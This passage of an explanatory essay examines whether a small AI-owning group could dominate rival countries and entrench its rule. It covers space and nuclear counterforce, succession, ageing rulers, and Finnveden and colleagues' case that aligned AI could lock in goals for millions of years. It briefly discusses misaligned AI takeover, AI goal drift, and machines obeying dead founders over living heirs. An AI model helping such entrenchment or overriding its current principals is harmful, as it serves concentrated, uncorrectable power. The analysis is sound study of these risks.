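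An elected government would struggle to block trade that helped its rivals catch up for long, but a small group that had seized power might manage it. Forethought points out that such a group could use obedient AI to control the whole economy and block any such trade. A techno-oligarchy is thus more likely than a democracy to seek dominance this way, although its members might disagree about giving up the income from trade.

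A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that copying would become much harder once AI did the research, because no human researchers would be left to leak secrets or spy. On this view, even a small country with a long enough lead could outgrow everyone, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. That condition would be hard to meet, because all the other countries would have a reason to do both if a small country were about to dominate the world.

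A company would find it harder still. If it started with $1 trillion of factories and robots, it would need nearly nine doublings to overtake the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. This would take about nine months at one doubling a month, but almost nine years at one a year, which was Forethought's estimate for the period just after AI matches people. In that time, competitors could catch up and the government could intervene. Forethought now thinks faster doubling is more plausible.

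### Control of space

A temporary lead could become permanent if the leading country used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that collected much of the rest would have an economy far larger than today's. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and remains powerful largely because of that land. But other countries would probably claim a share too, unless the leading country could keep them out.

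The United States has a very large lead in space launch. SpaceX carried about 75% of everything launched into space in 2025, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge. In a November 2026 podcast, Forethought discussed how the company's Starship rocket could raise the American share of launch capacity to around 99%. Cheap launches would also make it easier to put weapons in orbit. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes how the planned American missile shield revives Brilliant Pebbles, a late-1980s scheme for satellites that would destroy missiles in flight. That scheme needed more launches than anyone could easily provide then.

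Satellites that could shoot down missiles might also shoot down a rival's rockets, keeping it out of space. The rival could respond by jamming or hacking the satellites, blinding them with lasers or attacking launch sites. Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, expects the United States to build this capability but hold back from using it. A ruling group with fewer people to restrain it might not hold back. But a lead in launches would not by itself create an industry in space. Even orbital data centres depend on launch costs falling to about $100 per kilogram, as Parrack explained in Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space?*

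### Nuclear weapons

A country with nuclear weapons can resist a much richer one. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't force Russia to accept anything that threatens its government's survival. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study technology and national security, told 80,000 Hours that this depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. As long as several countries have it, even a large lead in AI may not let one country dominate the world.

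AI could threaten a country's second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, in three ways. It might find all of the country's nuclear weapons so that an attacker could destroy them at once, disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or make the attacker's missile defences good enough to stop the surviving missiles.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes. But defenders could add decoys, jam sensors and keep their submarines in protected waters. An attacker would also need near-perfect results, since one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If an attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, there would be a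 40% chance that at least one survived. The attacker's odds would be better if one breakthrough exposed all ten together.

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale thinks a country with a large enough lead in AI could become able to disarm a rival within two to five years. The defender could build more weapons, keep them on higher alert or seek allies and treaties, but the attacker's AI would counter these measures faster than the defender could adapt. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of civilians instead of millions, which might make leaders more willing to consider an attack.

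The disagreement is largely about speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's case is strongest if defenders have years to respond, and they accept that very fast progress could change the outcome. But an attacker could never rehearse the whole operation, and a president told that AI had located every Chinese weapon would have good reason to doubt it. A ruling group that had dismissed its sceptical generals might be more easily persuaded. Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their nuclear forces. Larger arsenals would be harder to destroy in one attack.

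Nuclear weapons could help a techno-oligarchy last by protecting it from invasion even after it fell behind its rivals. But they would not protect it from its own members or the people they rule. The Soviet Union, for example, broke up in 1991 despite having more than 25,000 warheads.

### Theft and sabotage

Weaker countries could also try to stop a leader before it became dominant. They could catch up quickly by stealing a model, but they would still need enough chips to run it on a large scale, and would have to steal again when the leader built a better one.

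Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a great power that feared for its survival would use cyberattacks, or even missiles, against a rival's data centres and power supply to stop it from building AI that surpassed people at everything of strategic importance. If every country expected this, none would race ahead. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the argument into three claims and reviews reasons to doubt each.

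Foreign rivals would have difficulty knowing when to attack. Unlike a missile launch, a company's decisive advance might come from better software, with no visible change at its data centre. Bombing a nuclear power is also extremely risky. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, when China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, but decided against it. Covert sabotage seems more likely than open attack, and it would probably delay whoever was ahead rather than stop them.

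### The United States and China in late 2026

Neither the United States nor China is close to dominating the other. China's best models are not far behind America's, but it has much less computing capacity. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. Comparing two sites doesn't measure the national gap, but the chip shortage affects the whole country.

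The United States is trying to widen the gap. Chinese companies had been getting around its export controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips rented abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

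Export controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. DeepSeek says Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, December 2026). Running a finished model is easier than training a new one, so this is only partial evidence that China can do without Nvidia.

The gap between the countries' models looks much smaller. In Raschka's comparison, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is only months behind the best closed one. The comparison leaves out unreleased models in both countries.

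A lead of a few months gives an American ruling group little chance of dominating China immediately, so China has little reason to fear it. The difference in chips could matter more later. If AI did most AI research, a country with ten times the computing capacity could run roughly ten times as many automated researchers. Its lead in models might grow unless the other country could copy the results or build enough chips of its own.

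## Succession and survival across generations

A ruling group that survived its foreign rivals would still have to replace its members as they aged and died. This is difficult for closed regimes because no election settles who comes next. AI might help by protecting a ruler from an heir who wants to take power early, by speeding up research into extending life, or by carrying out a founder's wishes after the founder dies.

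### The crown-prince problem

A dictator who names an heir creates a rival. Officials start to court the heir, who may seize power rather than wait. Sultan Qaboos of Oman took power in 1970 by overthrowing his own father, and Hamad bin Khalifa did the same in Qatar in 1995. But if a dictator names nobody, his allies don't know who will protect them later, so they may back a coup while they can still choose the successor. Political scientists call this dilemma the crown-prince problem.

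Many monarchies reduced the danger by always passing the throne to the eldest son. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800, and found in 2014 that rivals deposed fewer of them where this rule applied. Everyone knew whom to support, and the heir was usually young enough to wait. China's Qing dynasty instead tried keeping the heir's identity secret, after the Kangxi emperor had twice removed his chosen heir while his sons fought over the succession. Kangxi's son and successor, the Yongzheng emperor, wrote down his own heir's name and kept it in a sealed box in the palace.

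A ruler with operator-aligned guards could copy the Qing arrangement. The machines would secretly store the heir's name and start obeying the heir when the ruler died. No courtier could bribe them to reveal the name. But the machines would need some way to confirm the death, and whoever controlled that check could declare a living ruler dead.

Families that seized power in ancient Greece rarely kept it for long. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday* (2021) lists tyrannies in several cities, and none clearly lasted more than three generations. The Cypselids of Corinth did best, ruling from 657 to 582 BC. In Syracuse, the relatives of Dionysius I launched coups against one another, and assassins killed a later tyrant's grandson after he had ruled for one year.

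Modern regimes usually survive a ruler's death. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that the regime survived in 92% of the 79 cases in which a dictator died in office between 1946 and 2014. These rulers were probably more secure than most, since nobody had removed them first. Even so, if a regime loses a ruler every 20 years and each death has an 8% chance of ending it, succession adds only about 0.4 percentage points to its yearly risk of collapse.

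An oligarchy would have to replace its rulers more often than a dictatorship, but each replacement would matter less. Nine owners who each serve for 30 years would need about 15 replacements in half a century. If each replacement had a 2% chance of starting a fatal quarrel, the group would have a 74% chance of surviving all 15. Inheritance could also enlarge the group. If every owner left equal shares to two children, who did the same, nine owners would become 36 in two generations. Leaving everything to one child would keep the group small, but the other child would have a grievance and would know the family business well.

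### Caplan on heirs and freer neighbours

In *The totalitarian threat*, Bryan Caplan (2008) thinks succession is the main weakness of totalitarian states, which try to control nearly every part of people's lives. He asks whether the short lives of such states were inevitable or a matter of luck. Hitler's Germany fell because it lost a war. The other two main examples, the Soviet Union and China, changed when new leaders took over. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people live fairly normal lives and began to introduce markets.

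In extracts on the blog Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that a totalitarian state lasts only if each generation of leaders hands over to people who still believe in the system. But he says a state with freer neighbours must let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what those leaders see abroad may destroy their belief. Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, toured Canadian farms in 1983, two years before he became Soviet leader. His host, the Soviet ambassador Alexander Yakovlev, later helped design his reforms.

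Caplan concludes that any technology that helps solve the problem of succession would be especially dangerous. So would a move towards world government, because a totalitarian world state would have no freer neighbours to disillusion its heirs.

Caplan also thinks that different kinds of people rise to the top as a regime ages. He writes in one Econlib post that revolutions favour violent true believers who enjoy risk, while a settled regime attracts cautious opportunists, who greatly outnumber the believers after two generations. In another, from 2010, he says that Gorbachev's generation "just weren't evil enough to retain power".

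Some heirs don't fit this account. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland and Bashar al-Asad trained as an eye doctor in London, but both became brutal rulers. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for three generations. A milder successor doesn't always end a regime, either. China's Communist Party is still in power 50 years after Mao's death, quite possibly because Deng's reforms made the country richer. Gorbachev also had practical reasons to attempt reform, since the Soviet economy was barely growing.

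AI would weaken Caplan's dilemma. If machines did the research, a ruling group could keep up with foreign technology without sending its children abroad. But heirs who grew up in isolation, with AI tutors their parents had chosen, might be poor judges of the AI's advice.

### Rulers who don't age

A ruler who lived indefinitely could avoid succession. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, report that Caplan put the chance that an unageing Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80%. Their guest Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, disagreed. He had used data on political leaders to estimate how age changes a ruler's chance of losing power. When he removed the effect of age, the average authoritarian leader, who had ruled for about 12 years, stayed in power only about four years longer.

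The gain is small because insiders usually remove a dictator before old age does. Sandberg found that a ruler's risk of losing power is high at first, falls as the ruler gets rid of competitors, and slowly rises again later, partly because of age.

Caplan's 80% chance that Stalin would have stayed in power from 1953 to 2018 implies a yearly risk of losing power of about 0.3%. A ruler with Sandberg's new average of 16 years would have less than a 2% chance of lasting that long. But Stalin was far more secure than the average dictator, so both estimates could be right. An average gain of four years could mean that every dictator rules for four more years, or that two in every hundred rule for 200 more. For anyone worried about very long-lasting regimes, the second possibility is much worse.

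Sandberg's estimate also assumes that the other dangers stay the same. An average rule of 12 years corresponds to a yearly risk of about 8.3%, and an average of 16 years to about 6.3%, so ageing contributes roughly two percentage points. If AI protected rulers from coups and revolts, ageing would make up a much larger share of the remaining risk.

| Yearly risk from everything except ageing | Average rule with ageing | Average rule without ageing |
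|---|---|---|
| 6.3%, as in Sandberg's estimate | 12 years | 16 years |
| 3.1%, if AI halves it | 19 years | 32 years |
| 0.5%, if AI removes most of it | 39 years | 200 years |

This calculation treats the risk from ageing as constant, but that risk rises steeply in old age, so 39 years is probably too high. Even so, ending ageing would help an ordinary dictator only a little, but would greatly help one already protected from other people by AI.

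The average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55, according to Nyrup in *The Case Against Eternal Life*. Longer lives would make the crown-prince problem worse. An heir who expects to inherit in 20 years might wait, but the heir of an unageing ruler would never inherit without a coup. Even owners who don't age can change their minds, so a group of them could still fall out or lose interest in ruling.

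### Preserving a goal with AI

Rulers could also try to preserve their aims instead of themselves. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that labour-replacing AI would make it possible to preserve aims for millions of years. Their argument has four premises.

1. **AI can store a complicated goal exactly.** A written constitution leaves out most of what its authors thought. An AI could spend years discussing difficult cases with the founders, and its owners could then save a copy and consult it centuries later. If scientists learned to reproduce a human brain in software, the owners could even consult the founders themselves.
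2. **Copies and error correction can preserve the goal.** Computers can compare many copies of the same data and repair any that change. If the copies are far apart, an earthquake or fire can't destroy them all.
3. **Aligned AI can carry the goal out.** Human officials have their own ambitions, whereas AI could do all the institution's essential work without wanting anything else.
4. **A dominant institution can suppress every threat.** If it starts with more military and economic power than everyone else combined, it can make enough loyal AI to watch anyone who might become dangerous.

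Error correction is the easiest premise to check. Suppose each copy of an instruction has a 1% chance per year of developing an error in one particular digit. Once a year, the computers compare their copies and overwrite any that disagree with the majority. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two fail in the same year. If each copy's chance of error is *p*, the chance of a wrong majority is

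3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

| Copies | Chance of a wrong majority in one year | Chance of at least one in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Almost certain |
| 3 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1 in 82,000 |

Each extra pair of copies reduces the risk about 30-fold. A long set of instructions needs more protection because it has more digits that could change. But real computers make far fewer errors than this calculation assumes, and they can use more efficient methods than simple copying. The calculation also assumes that copies fail independently. A bad update sent to every copy would defeat this protection, just as one trick could defeat ten identical guards.

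The third premise would stop people from ignoring a ruler's wishes after he dies, as they have often done. Louis XIV left a will that limited the power of his nephew, the Duke of Orléans, who was to govern for the five-year-old heir. The day after the king died in 1715, the high court in Paris set those limits aside. The king's wishes were clear, but the people who had to carry them out preferred to deal with the duke. A machine army that still obeyed the dead king would have made it harder for the judges to overrule him.

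Finnveden and colleagues think the owners would need to solve only an easier version of the alignment problem, because their AI could be about as capable as a person rather than far more capable. A dominant institution could also ban competing AI, which would give it time for slow and expensive tests. If nobody learns to align AI at all, they expect misaligned AI to take over, which would also end human oligarchy.

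The cost of meeting the fourth premise depends on how closely the institution watches people. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, having an AI of that size watch one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. If computing became 100 times cheaper, the cost would fall below $900 a year. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that such close surveillance would be necessary. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

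Finnveden and colleagues make these claims about what would be possible, and say little about whether anyone would do it. They assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution, or that it has somehow become dominant already. They are most confident that stability could last millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve that by giving up all progress. Lasting trillions of years would require space travel and perhaps dealing with alien civilisations.

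Finnveden and colleagues mainly worry that an AI's goals could drift. Error correction protects stored data, but an AI has to keep learning to be useful, and learning might change its goals. People's values seem to be mixed up with their habits and beliefs, and the same may be true of AI. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting AI systems often from a tested copy, and having copies that have learned less supervise those that have learned more. They think this would probably work, but can't rule out every source of drift.

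### Where permanent instructions could fail

People can disagree about what an instruction means even when its wording survives perfectly. The US Constitution has banned "unreasonable searches" since 1791, long before phones existed. In 2018 the Supreme Court split five to four over whether this meant police normally needed a warrant to obtain records of where someone's phone had been.

A techno-oligarchy would face similar questions. Suppose nine founders tell their AI to keep power in their families forever. Two centuries later, the AI might have to decide whether an adopted child, a clone or a software copy of a founder counts as family. The owners could ask a saved AI that knew the founders well, but someone would first have to explain 200 years of history to it, and the explanation could influence its answer. Finnveden and colleagues would give several copies different explanations and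 let them discuss the case. If they still disagreed, the institution could choose an option that was safe but not ideal. That may be good enough for a rule about weapons, but a family that lost its share of power would probably not accept it.

Voting among copies doesn't prevent every kind of drift either. Suppose 101 copies hear a new moral argument that the founders would have rejected. If each independently has a 40% chance of accepting it, the majority will accept it only about 2% of the time, but if that chance is 60%, the majority will accept it about 98% of the time. Voting removes random mistakes but amplifies tendencies the copies share. The rulers could stop the AI from hearing such arguments, and Finnveden and colleagues mention halting philosophy, or even technology, as extreme options. But a regime could safely halt technology only if it had no foreign rivals.

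The owners would also have to agree on a goal. If each of nine owners independently had a 70% chance of accepting a particular permanent charter, the chance that all nine accepted it would be only 4%. They could negotiate a compromise and build AI to enforce it, but they would face the same problems of trust as in any other pact between them. They would also be more reluctant to sign a permanent charter than a temporary one, because nobody could correct a mistake in it. If they left a way to change the charter, an heir or a thief might use it too.

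Dominance is the hardest assumption for a techno-oligarchy to meet. A group that ruled one country would still have foreign enemies, and the arguments about storage and loyalty do not rule out defeat by another country's army. Finnveden and colleagues show how a power that had already won might keep its position, but they leave open how likely anyone is to win.

Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, agrees that AI could preserve values without error. It contrasts this with North Korea, whose leaders have differed in personality, health and ability. But some of that variation may have helped the regime adapt, and an AI that repeated the founder's policies exactly would also repeat the founder's mistakes.

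### Hanson and Karnofsky on competition

The economist Robin Hanson is one of the main critics of the idea that AI will freeze society's values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he complains that William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* mixes up different ways that values could become fixed. One power might take over and forbid change, or competition might gradually make some values more common until they stopped changing. The second process needs no ruler, and it might produce values that no founder wanted.

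Hanson's wider objection is that societies will keep competing. A government could have complete control at home and still lose to a rival that worked harder or used better technology. Hanson also argued in *The Age of Em* (2016) that minds and software become less flexible as they adapt to more tasks, so newer ones eventually replace them. Restarting an old copy would restore flexibility, but the copy would not know about the present.

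Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, takes lock-in seriously but doubts his own case for it. His *Weak point in “most important century”* lists reasons why past rulers could not keep things as they were. They died, new generations replaced old ones, governments couldn't monitor everything, and natural events such as changes in the climate disrupted their plans. Many modern governments also want to improve society rather than freeze it. Advanced technology could weaken all of these causes of change, especially in a society of "digital people", people who exist as software. Of the causes of change, he thinks technology is least likely to remove competition between societies.

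Karnofsky gives three replies to Hanson. The first country to develop AI that does scientific research might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months and win, which would end the competition. The major powers might instead divide up space and promise to leave one another alone. Or space settlements might be easier to defend than to attack. All three are possible, but they depend on facts about future technology that nobody knows. The first also requires the leader to use its advantage before others copy its work.

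If competition continues, the long-term future might be partly predictable. Karnofsky describes Hanson's vision as a world full of beings that work almost constantly because they have to compete to survive. The owners of AI would be badly suited to such a world. An oligarchy that spent a tenth of its income on its owners' pleasures would grow more slowly than a rival that spent nothing on such pleasures, and might eventually have to choose between its owners' comfort and its own survival.

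Karnofsky and Finnveden et al. also argue more generally that lock-in will happen eventually, because a society can choose to stop changing at any time but can't choose to start again once it is locked. If the chance of becoming locked were 1% per century and locked societies never escaped, a society would have a 63% chance of being locked after 10,000 years. If locked societies also had a 1% chance of escaping per century, a society would in the long run spend only half its time locked. With a 10% chance of escaping, that would fall to about 9%.

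### Fifty years and a million years

An order that could last 50 years might have almost no chance of lasting a million. A yearly risk of 1.4% gives an even chance of lasting 50 years. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the yearly risk must be below about 1 in 1,400, and for a million years it must be below about 1 in 1.4 million. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or causing a permanent collapse of civilisation. That is about one in a million per year, which is enough by itself to make surviving a million years less likely than not. They think a society run by AI would be safer, because it could use nuclear power to survive years without sunlight.

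A ruling group wouldn't have to solve all these problems at the start. It could first invest enough to feel safe for a few decades, then use that time to make itself safe for a few centuries. The owners could therefore begin before the technology was ready and before they agreed on what to preserve. They might also have selfish reasons to begin. If AI compressed decades of political and technological change into a few years, they might need a much more stable society just to keep power until they died. Once they had paid for surveillance and reliable machines, extra stability might cost fairly little.

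Suppose the order has a 1% yearly risk of ending under its first generation of rulers, and the risk halves with each new generation. If each generation rules for 30 years, the order has a 74% chance of surviving the first, then an 86% chance of surviving the second and a 93% chance of surviving the third. Its chance of lasting all 90 years is 59%, compared with 40% if the yearly risk stayed at 1%. Most of the danger comes under the first generation, while the founders are probably still in charge.

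A ruling order that each generation must help maintain could end whenever one generation chose to stop. If each generation had a 90% chance of continuing, there would be only a 35% chance that ten in a row did so. The founders could prevent this by making the order permanent themselves, but they would then have to decide everything while their technology was least reliable.

Estimates of how likely a very long-lasting regime is depend heavily on judgement. In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. 80,000 Hours puts the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at below 1%. It assumes that a ruler with the necessary technology who tried to entrench their rule permanently would succeed only about 5% of the time, partly because the rest of the world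 would resist. Both estimates are for totalitarianism rather than techno-oligarchy, which might leave people's private lives alone and would not need to rule the world to last for decades.

### Rulers who choose to change

Even a perfectly secure ruling group could decide to give up power. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969 and expected him to preserve the Spanish dictatorship. Franco died in 1975, and within two years the new king had helped bring about free elections. In Bhutan, King Jigme Singye Wangchuck began handing over his powers without facing a revolution. He abdicated in favour of his son in 2006, and the country held its first parliamentary elections soon afterwards.

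Rulers may find reform easier when they feel safe. Dan Slater and Joseph Wong argued in 2013 that strong ruling parties sometimes allow democracy because they expect to do well in it. Taiwan's ruling party ended martial law in 1987, won the first direct presidential election in 1996 and didn't lose the presidency until 2000. But the party also faced pressure from protesters and from the United States, and a dominant techno-oligarchy might face neither.

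Moral beliefs can also change among people who profit from an injustice. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s and paid slave owners £20 million in compensation. Historians disagree about how much economic interests contributed, but moral conviction clearly mattered. Much of the pressure came from ordinary people, including hundreds of thousands who had signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792. A ruling group that controlled what people could read and say might never hear from such a movement, and in that case its own children would have to start one.

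One reform-minded heir could change a dictatorship but might achieve little in an oligarchy. Suppose each new dictator or council member has a 20% chance of wanting to share power. Over ten generations, a dictatorship would have an 89% chance of getting at least one such ruler. A council of nine would need at least five such members at once. If members made up their minds independently, the chance of that would be about 2% in each generation and 18% over ten. But people who grow up together often change their views together. If a new moral idea raised each member's chance of supporting reform to 50%, the council would have a 50% chance of a majority for reform in a single generation.

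Founders who feared that their heirs would share power could order their AI to block any reform. But if the heirs wanted to share power and the AI refused, the heirs would keep their wealth and lose their position as the ruling group, because the AI would be following the founders' instructions instead of theirs.
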